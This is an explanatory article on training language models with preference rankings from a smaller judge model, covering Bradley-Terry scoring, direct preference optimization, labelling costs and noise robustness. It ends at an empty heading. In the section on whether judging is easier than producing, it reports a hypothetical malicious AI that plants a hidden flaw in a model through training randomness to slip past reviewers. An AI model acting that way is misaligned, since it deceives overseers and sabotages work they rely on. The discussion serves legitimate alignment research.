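# Training language models on a weaker model's rankings instead of human-written demonstrations

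## What does it mean to train a model on a weaker model's rankings?

Developers train the language models behind products such as ChatGPT in at least two rounds. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, most of it from the internet. The second round turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, which requires some signal of what a good answer looks like. People can provide that signal by writing answers for the model to copy. Another method is to have a model generate two answers to the same request and have a judge pick the better one. Training then makes the chosen answer more probable and the other less so. The judge may be a person or another language model, even one that is smaller, cheaper and less capable than the model in training. A small judge could seldom write the better answer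 itself, so the case for using one rests on the claims that picking is easier than writing and that the larger model already has most of the ability the rankings are meant to bring out.

### Base models

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next in the training text.

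Answering a question is a different task from predicting the next line of a web page. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this mismatch is part of the reason GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, could produce untruthful or toxic text. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated it in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. On a web page, such a request might appear in a list of classroom exercises, and the most likely next line would then be another exercise. Users of GPT-3 therefore phrased their requests as unfinished text. One typical prompt in Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, is a numbered list of baby names for a boy that breaks off after "3."

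A second difficulty remains even when the model does answer. Internet text comes from both good and bad writers, and a model that predicts it accurately reproduces the mixture. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. The model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

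### Demonstrations and verdicts

A demonstration is an answer, usually written by a person, for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrations word by word, with the same objective as pretraining. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, it lowers $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists three problems with this objective. It does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It rewards the model for copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones. When the model writes on its own, it has to continue from its own earlier words, which may look unlike anything in the demonstrations.

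The other kind of signal is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt asks who the South African president is. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma", while the chosen answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands. A preference carries far less information than a demonstration would. This pair doesn't show whether the first answer was rejected because it gave the wrong name or because it was too curt, so a model has to work that out from many pairs. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

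### From prompt to trained model

Tao and Li (2024) ran the whole procedure with a weak judge in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, and their experiment is a convenient example.

The developer first collects prompts. Tao and Li took theirs from a public collection of conversations released by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and had about 100,000 training examples left after filtering. Each prompt then needs two answers. A developer can sample both from one model, because drawing tokens at random gives a different answer each time, or take them from several models. The Anthropic collection already had two model-written answers per prompt.

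Next, the weaker model picks the better answer in each pair. Tao and Li used OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters. They trained it on the human verdicts for one part of the collection and discarded the verdicts for the rest. OPT-125M then scored both answers in each remaining pair, and they treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

Other researchers use a ready-made model as the judge instead of training one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) wrote a prompt that contained the task, the text and two candidate answers and ended with "Preferred Response=". They took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token, which gives a graded preference such as 60 to 40. Language models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged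 the results.

In the last step, the developer trains the strong model, or student, on the pairs. This preference tuning makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Tao and Li's main students had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, roughly ten to a hundred times the size of the judge. The judge had learned from human verdicts on between a sixteenth and half of the data, depending on the run, but people wrote none of the answers.

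### How a verdict becomes a number

A training procedure needs something it can raise or lower by small steps, and "A is better than B" is not yet that. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

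Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins with probability 0.73. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if A's score is 3 higher, it is 0.95. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

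A reward model is a neural network that learns such scores from preference pairs. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Training shifts the scores to reduce the total loss.

The formula allows for a judge's mistakes but assumes they become vanishingly rare as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues thought human raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so they assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the better option therefore never exceeds 95 percent, however large the gap.

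In the classic method, the student then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushes the student towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the student close to the reference model, which is the student as it was before preference tuning. Without the penalty, the student could drift towards text that the reward model no longer scores reliably.

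### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known result about the penalised objective. The ideal student takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a factor that depends only on the prompt, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Read in the other direction, the same equation gives the score of an answer from the two models' probabilities: apart from a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, $r$ equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer is under the student than under the reference model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on nothing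 but the two language models. Write $s(y)$ for the score that they imply for an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, whose parameters $\theta$ change during training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which stays fixed. The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with this score in place of the reward model's:

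$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The loss is an average over all $N$ preference pairs, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

At the start the student and the reference model are identical, both scores are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training makes the chosen answer $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely and the rejected answer less likely by the same factor. The scores then differ by $0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$, and the loss falls to 0.31. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a factor of 148 comes to only about 2.5 percent per token. With $\beta$ at 1, the log-probabilities would need to change only a tenth as much to give the same loss, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer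 to where it began.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step's weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the student comes to agree with the judge, reaching 0.27 at the point just described. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The weighting has a drawback when the judge is weak, because a pair gets the most weight when the student's ordering contradicts the judge's, whether the student or the judge is wrong.

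With SFT, a developer could discard the rejected answers and fine-tune on the chosen ones, and the model would learn to write answers like those, including their flaws. Preference tuning teaches the model the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers open with the same clumsy sentence, SFT makes that sentence more likely, while in the DPO loss its effects on the two answers cancel. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model that had already been through SFT on human-written summaries. Further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the model. After DPO on the pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time. In a separate check, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another.

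### From human comparisons to AI feedback

Learning from comparisons predates chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one that looked better, taking three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers used comparisons partly because people can recognise many behaviours they cannot demonstrate, such as moving a body with joints unlike their own.

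In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarization, using 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. Labelers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained with SFT alone. The comparison-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of their advantage, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

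In 2022, InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.) extended the method to a wide range of instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, so the rankings contained at least 199,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of cases, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

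Until later in 2022, the judges were people. Then, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave part of the judging to a language model. They wrote roughly ten principles, presented each pair of answers as a multiple-choice question, and asked the model which answer better fitted a given principle. The model judged only harmlessness, and they kept human labels for helpfulness. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In work that first appeared in 2023, Lee and colleagues made the direct comparison between AI and human verdicts that was still missing. On summarization, human raters preferred the student trained on AI verdicts to a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) baseline 71 percent of the time, and the student trained on human verdicts 73 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be noise.

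All of these language-model projects used SFT. InstructGPT learned from demonstrations first and rankings second, so its success doesn't show that rankings alone would have been enough. The source of the text to imitate changed over the years. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on a model's own answers after it had criticised and rewritten them, and Tao and Li fine-tuned on the answers that their small judge had chosen.

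### Weak judges, weak writers and strong judges

"AI feedback" covers several arrangements, and a result from one does not necessarily apply to the others. In Tao and Li's main experiment, a weak model judged answers and a strong model learned from its verdicts. A large Anthropic model had written the answers, so they did not depend on the judge's writing ability. The judge was weak only in that it was tiny, and it had been trained on human verdicts for exactly this kind of comparison. On their measures, students trained on its verdicts did about as well as students trained on human ones.

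Small models can instead write both answers in each pair, so that even the chosen answer may be worse than what the strong model training on them could have written. This set-up may hardly need a judge, because a rule of thumb can replace one, such as assuming that the larger of two small models wrote the better answer.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues used a judge stronger than the student. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, labelled pairs for the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Learning from a more capable judge is much easier, so the student's success is weak evidence that a less capable judge would be good enough. When they used a judge the same size as the student, human raters still preferred the student's summaries to the SFT baseline's 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent with the large judge.

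## Why is ranking cheaper than writing?

A developer who replaces human-written answers with a small model's rankings makes three changes. The labeller ranks answers instead of writing one, a model does the work instead of a person, and the model is small instead of large. Each change saves money, but the amounts differ greatly. Most published estimates compare the cost of a model's ranking with the cost of a person's, so they don't show whether ranking is cheaper than writing.

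### Comparing instead of writing

In an OpenAI project on summarizing novels, the same trained labelers wrote summaries of book passages and compared model-written ones. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that reading a passage took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4 and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Including reading time, a comparison took 4 minutes, about 40 percent less than the 6.5 minutes for a demonstration.

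Collecting one comparison per passage saves only a modest amount of time, because the labeler has to read the passage either way. Wu and colleagues therefore usually collected three comparisons per passage, which cut the time per comparison to 1.8 minutes, less than a third of the time for a demonstration. They also tried collecting several demonstrations per passage, but each labeler's summaries of the same passage were very similar.

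With long material, reading takes nearly all the time. Labelers needed more than 12 hours to read a book and a little over an hour to summarize it. Someone comparing two summaries would still have to read the book, and would save at most about one of the thirteen hours.

The gap seems even smaller when measured in money. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compares an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-written demonstration with $0.67 per human comparison, and puts the ratio between 2:1 and 1:1. The ratio is rough because the prices come from different projects with different texts. At $0.50, the demonstration would be cheaper than the comparison. For human labelers, comparing instead of writing saves between nothing and a factor of three or four.

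### A model instead of a person

The $0.67 for a human label comes from Lee and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost about $0.06. They calculated both figures from price lists. For the AI label they used GPT-4's price, then $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, although their own judge was PaLM 2. The average prompt had 830 tokens, the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and each comparison ran twice, which comes to 5.7 cents. For the human label they applied Google Cloud's rate for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words of a post and its two summaries. Their estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, paying experts more and setting up the model.

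Other estimates from those years vary more widely. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated human raters with a pool of OpenAI models for $6 per 1,000 comparisons. Crowd workers cost about $3,000 for 10,000, which is 50 times as much per comparison. A whole experiment cost $70 with simulated raters and $3,150 with human raters, a factor of 45. Part of this saving comes from noise added to match the inconsistency of human raters. *AlpacaFarm* reversed a quarter of the simulated verdicts at random, which is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin flips, so a model had to judge only half of the pairs.

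In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent paid ¥0.32 per prompt to have GPT-3.5 Turbo rank nine answers, or ¥0.35 with extra checks for correctness. Human verdicts cost them ¥6.3 per pair of answers, because three annotators labelled each pair. They put the human cost at about ¥150 per prompt, but labelling all 36 pairs among nine answers would cost ¥227 at that rate. On either figure the model was several hundred times cheaper, though without the extra checks its verdicts on maths problems were little better than chance.

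Models have become much cheaper since then. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from July 2026, when Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, cost $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written. At those prices, the model label that Lee and colleagues priced at 6 cents would cost about $0.00055, roughly 1,200 times less than their human label. Estimates of the cost of human labels have not fallen in the same way. Annotators' labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair, and Banerjee and colleagues assume $1.30.

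The price per label leaves out some large costs for both human and model labels. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a typical contract for human data is worth about $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while still revising the instructions. With a model, the main hidden cost is the human labels used to train or check the judge. Tao and Li trained their small judge on at least about 6,000 human labels, which would cost roughly $2,000 to $8,000 at $0.30 to $1.30 each, far more than running a model that small.

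Using a model instead of a person makes writing demonstrations cheaper too. In *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), a model-written example cost one or two cents, compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one. In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce both demonstrations and comparisons for school maths problems, paying $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. Comparisons were cheaper, but only by a factor of about two.

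For a model, comparing two answers can cost more than writing one, because providers charge for every token the model reads or writes. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each answer has 200. At the July 2026 price, Qwen3-32B writes one answer for about $0.00015. To judge a pair, it reads the prompt and both answers, 500 tokens in all, then reads them again with the answers in the other order. That costs about $0.00029, even if the verdict is a single token.

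Judges that reason at length cost even more. For their helpfulness data, Banerjee and colleagues paid about $16 to generate roughly 106,000 conversations, each with two final answers, and $1,053 to judge the answers. They collected 32 votes per pair from Qwen3-32B, which wrote close to 390 tokens per vote. A single vote per pair would have cost about $33, twice as much as generating the conversations, partly because a smaller and cheaper model generated them.

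Ranking is usually cheaper than writing for people, but not necessarily for models. Developers usually ask a small model for rankings because it may judge answers better than it writes them.

### A small model instead of a large one

Using a smaller judge often saves little in absolute terms. In July 2026, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cost $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.08 per million written. With the token counts from Lee and colleagues, a label from this model would cost about $0.00009, a sixth of the price with Qwen3-32B. Labeling 100,000 pairs would cost $9 instead of $55, a saving that would pay a human annotator for about two hours.

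In two papers that measured prices, smaller judge models cost less than larger ones. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), 1,000 labels cost $0.21 from a judge with fewer than 10 billion parameters and $0.48 from a larger one, which agreed with people slightly more. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), a panel of three smaller models cost one-seventh to one-eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

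The cost difference is larger when the alternative is an expensive commercial model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports tests from September 2026 in which 1,000 judgments against a grading rubric cost $0.37, $0.84 and $4.11 with three language models, and about $0.013 with a specialised decision model.

Using a strong model as a judge can be expensive in a full training project. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents for each of the 271,000 prompts whose answers it scored. Geng and colleagues instead labeled the larger model's answer as the better one, which made the labels free. They also used small models to write the answers, which cut the computation for generating them to about 6 percent of the original.

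### Is judging easier than producing?

A weaker model's rankings are useful only if it can recognise better answers than it could write. Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating is very generally easier than producing. His formal example is that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, which implies that there are many problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot always find quickly. He also gives everyday examples: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build.

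Leike also estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Two committees reviewing the same papers still agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. That is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it looks, because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that accepted a quarter at random would agree about 62 percent of the time.

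Lambert claims that both people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it, and that a model may detect signs of quality even when it can't produce a good answer at all. He offers this as the original reason for collecting preference data but gives no measurements for it.

Leike lists exceptions to this principle. Writing your own signature is easier than checking whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether encrypted data contains one. The principle is also less reliable when the writer tries to fool the judge. Leike imagines a malicious AI that plants a flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss the flaw. He leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it. In that case, rewriting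 the program might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Many of Leike's favourable examples have a result that anyone can see. Spectators have a scoreboard and phone buyers can use the phone, but someone judging two answers to a history question often has only the text. Leike notes that poor products flood the market when buyers can't see their quality, as with nutritional supplements.

The book project shows how a labeler can miss an error. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. Wu and colleagues' model saw only the passage with the request and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Labelers were told to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so those who followed the instructions could not have caught the mistake. Errors can also be hard to catch in long answers,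 because one wrong step anywhere can spoil the whole answer and the judge has to find it.

Even if judging is easier than writing for every model, it may still be too hard for a particular small model. A small model could plausibly compare two summaries of a short post. With two long proofs or large programs, it might not follow either one, and its rankings would then be of little use even though they cost less.

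### What the same budget buys

A $1,000 budget shows how the savings combine. Suppose human labelers earn $21 an hour, the median rate Dubois and colleagues paid, and work at the speed Wu and colleagues measured. Suppose also that labels from a small judge model cost $0.21 per 1,000, and that generating the answers costs another $0.15 per 1,000 pairs, as it did for Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data.

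| Kind of label | Cost of one label | Labels for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $2.28 (6.5 minutes) | 440 |
| Human comparison, one per passage | $1.40 (4 minutes) | 710 |
| Human comparison, three per passage | $0.63 (1.8 minutes) | 1,590 |
| Comparison by a 32-billion-parameter judge, 32 votes | $0.0102 | 98,000 |
| Comparison by a small judge, one vote | $0.00036 | 2.8 million |

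Human comparisons would also need model-written answers, but at these prices the answers would cost less than a dollar in total. The last two rows assume shorter texts than Wu and colleagues' book passages, so a small judge would label fewer pairs if it worked from those passages. Few developers could use 2.8 million labels anyway, since even Tülu 3 had only 271,000 prompts.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this comparison in practice, though without human demonstrations. They spent equal sums on human-labelled and AI-labelled preference pairs and trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO. A separate model judged how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers. With AI-labelled pairs, the models gained most of their improvement from the first few hundred dollars of data and then levelled off. At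 budgets of $1,000 or less, which bought at most 769 human-labelled pairs, training on human labels never did better than training on AI labels.

At a budget of $13,000, human pairs overtook the best AI-labelled result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summarization they never caught up: the Llama student's best win rate was 72 percent with AI-labelled pairs and 59 percent with human ones. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the AI-labelled results plateaued early because all the data came from one small writer model and one judge, so extra pairs added little new.

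Their result depends on the price of human labels. They found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but Dubois and colleagues paid about $0.30. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 3,300 human-labeled pairs, and the price gap on helpfulness would shrink from about 130-fold to 30-fold. Their judge was also about four times the size of the students, so the experiment measures the gain from replacing a person with a model but does not test a weaker judge.

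### How much one comparison tells the student

A count of labels flatters comparisons, because each one carries so little information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely outcomes. If the student already expects answer A to win with probability $p$, the verdict supplies on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

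bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9. Comparing several answers doesn't escape this limit. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise verdicts, but there are only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

A demonstration $y$ contains $-\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)$ bits of information, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the student assigns to the full text. A 200-token answer averaging 1.5 bits per token contains 300 bits, and Wu and colleagues think a demonstration may contain thousands. If each contains 300 bits, the 440 demonstrations in the table contain about 130,000 bits, while the 1,590 human comparisons contain fewer than 1,600.

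A weak judge's verdicts contain even less information. If the judge agrees with a person 70 percent of the time, and is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer the person prefers, each verdict gives only about 0.12 bits about the person's choice. The 2.8 million verdicts in the table could together give about 330,000 bits, but only if the judge's errors were independent. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar pairs, and more labels from the same judge don't correct them.

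Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, however, because many of the bits in a demonstration record arbitrary choices of wording. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on the book passages, using a 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and about 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, the model clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Once the model had seen enough demonstrations, another comparison improved it more than another full summary did, even though the comparison contained less than one bit and took less than a third of the time to collect.

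Raghavendra and colleagues found that training only on demonstrations gave the best results below about 1,000 examples, counting each demonstration or comparison as one example. They ran more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, from summarization to school maths. With more examples, the best mixtures contained more comparisons. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

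## How can rankings steer a model pretrained on noisy internet text?

A single ranking carries too little information to show a model how to write a good answer. Training on rankings therefore relies on a base model that already writes good answers some of the time, and makes those answers more frequent. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the rarer good examples in its training data.

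### How far the probabilities move

Preference tuning weighs the Bradley-Terry scores $r$ against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ: the average, over the answers the student gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For a single prompt, the student $\pi$ should maximise

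$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is an average over the student's answers. To find the best student, start with a candidate:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. After substituting this for $r$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

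$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the student. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best student is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probability for each answer is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

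Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the reference model gives one of four kinds of answer. (A single answer of 200 tokens has a minute probability, so it is easier to think in kinds.)

| Kind of answer | Reward | Reference model | Best student, β = 1 | Best student, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: more homework questions | 0 | 0.70 | 0.332 | 0.063 |
| B: a vague reply | 1 | 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.133 |
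| C: correct but muddled | 2 | 0.09 | 0.315 | 0.442 |
| D: correct and clear | 3 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.363 |

With β at 1, the rewards multiply the four probabilities by 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. The products are 0.70, 0.54, 0.67 and 0.20, which add up to 2.11, and dividing each by 2.11 gives the fourth column. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39, 54.6 and 403.

At β = 1, answer D becomes almost ten times as likely, but A remains the most common answer. The reference model favoured A over D by 70 to 1, and the reward raises D's odds against A by only a factor of 20. At β = 0.5 the factor is 403, so D overtakes A. The student still doesn't always answer D, because the penalty would be too high. At β = 1, for example, always answering D would bring a reward of 3 and a penalty of $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6, for a total of −1.6. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.41, and the best student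 scores 0.75. As β approaches zero, the best student comes closer to always answering D, and as β grows, it comes closer to the reference model.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In theory, tuning a student at β = 1 and then again at β = 1 with the same rewards, starting from its new probabilities, gives the same result as tuning it once at β = 0.5.

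Real training only approximates this result, because the formula assumes that the student's probabilities can take any values and that every reward is known. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a typical answer in a preference dataset appears in a single comparison. The student therefore has to generalise from rankings of answers to other prompts, learning for instance that clear explanations tend to be preferred.

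### Answers the model never gives

Suppose the reference model gives a fifth answer, E, with probability zero, and E's reward is 10. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, but multiplying it by zero still gives zero. E's probability stays at zero however large the reward or small β is. Equivalently, the penalty would be infinite if the model gave E even once in a billion answers.

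Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO can represent any set of rewards assumes that every reference probability is above zero, which holds for language models because they don't assign any token a probability of exactly zero. In practice, an answer with a tiny probability is still a problem. If E had a probability of one in a million, the formula would give it 98 percent at β = 0.5. But that calculation assumes E's reward is known, and the judge can't rank an answer that is never sampled. Even among 200,000 answers to questions of this kind, enough for 100,000 pairs, E has about an 18 percent chance of appearing.

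Training on rankings can still lead a model to a rare answer if it can get there through gradually better ones. After one round of tuning, the developer can sample new answers from the improved student, have the judge rank them and train again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop for InstructGPT, although most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. If the student's answers never show even part of the missing skill, the loop doesn't help, and someone or something else has to write the answer.

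### Why a fallible judge can be enough

Suppose a judge without random lapses would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that chance then flips each verdict with probability $e$, whichever answer won. The dataset records A as the winner in two cases: A won and the verdict stood, with probability $(1-e)p$, or A lost and the verdict flipped, with probability $e(1-p)$. Adding them gives the observed preference:

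$$p_{\text{obs}} = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $e$ at 0.3, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66, one of 0.6 becomes 0.54, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.38. As long as $e$ is below one half, any preference above one half stays above it, so the order of the answers stays the same, but the preference's distance from one half is multiplied by $1-2e$. At $e = 0.5$ the verdicts are coin flips, and beyond that the order reverses. Christiano and colleagues assumed that human raters have a 10 percent chance of answering at random, which corresponds to an $e$ of 0.05.

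If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that rank the answers correctly will do, as Sun and colleagues note. In preference tuning, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. With 30 percent of verdicts flipped, a true score gap of 1 looks like 0.37 and a gap of 3 looks like 0.76, so the student moves less than it should. Lowering β only partly compensates for this, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

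Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, estimate that when a fraction $e$ of verdicts is flipped, training needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same quality. The factor is 1.6 when 10 percent of verdicts are flipped, 6 at 30 percent, 25 at 40 percent and 100 at 45 percent. Their proof covers a simplified kind of model and a version of the DPO loss that corrects for a known flip rate. At the prices in the $1,000 comparison, 25 verdicts from a small judge cost less than one cent, while a single human comparison cost at least 63 cents. A judge whose mistakes were random could therefore be wrong 40 percent of the time and still be cheaper than human comparisons.

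The student can also end up more reliable than the judge, because it learns from the judge's overall tendency across many comparisons. Suppose a model explains things clearly in 30 percent of its answers, and the judge picks a clear answer over an unclear one only 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry score gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for clear answers is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the ideal student writes clearly 96 percent of the time.

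Chowdhury and colleagues tested how randomly reversed preference labels affect training. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, a score that stands in for human evaluation. The researchers trained on 10,000 preference pairs after reversing 40 percent of them at random. DPO on the uncorrupted pairs reached an average reward of 0.99. On the corrupted pairs, it reached 0.93 after 200 training steps, dropped to 0.72 after 400 and then settled at 0.88. The researchers also tested a corrected loss, which subtracts part of the loss that each pair would have with its labels swapped, so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. With this loss, the reward stayed at 0.99 throughout. Positive reviews are an easy target, and the researchers had removed pairs whose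 answers were nearly equal, so the result shows that tuning can work despite heavy random noise, but not how a real judge's errors would affect it.

A real judge probably errs more often when two answers are close in quality. Sun and colleagues make this assumption about human annotators, drawing on psychological research. Such errors do less harm than flips that are equally likely for every pair, because the wrongly preferred answer is nearly as good as the other.

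### Errors that don't average out

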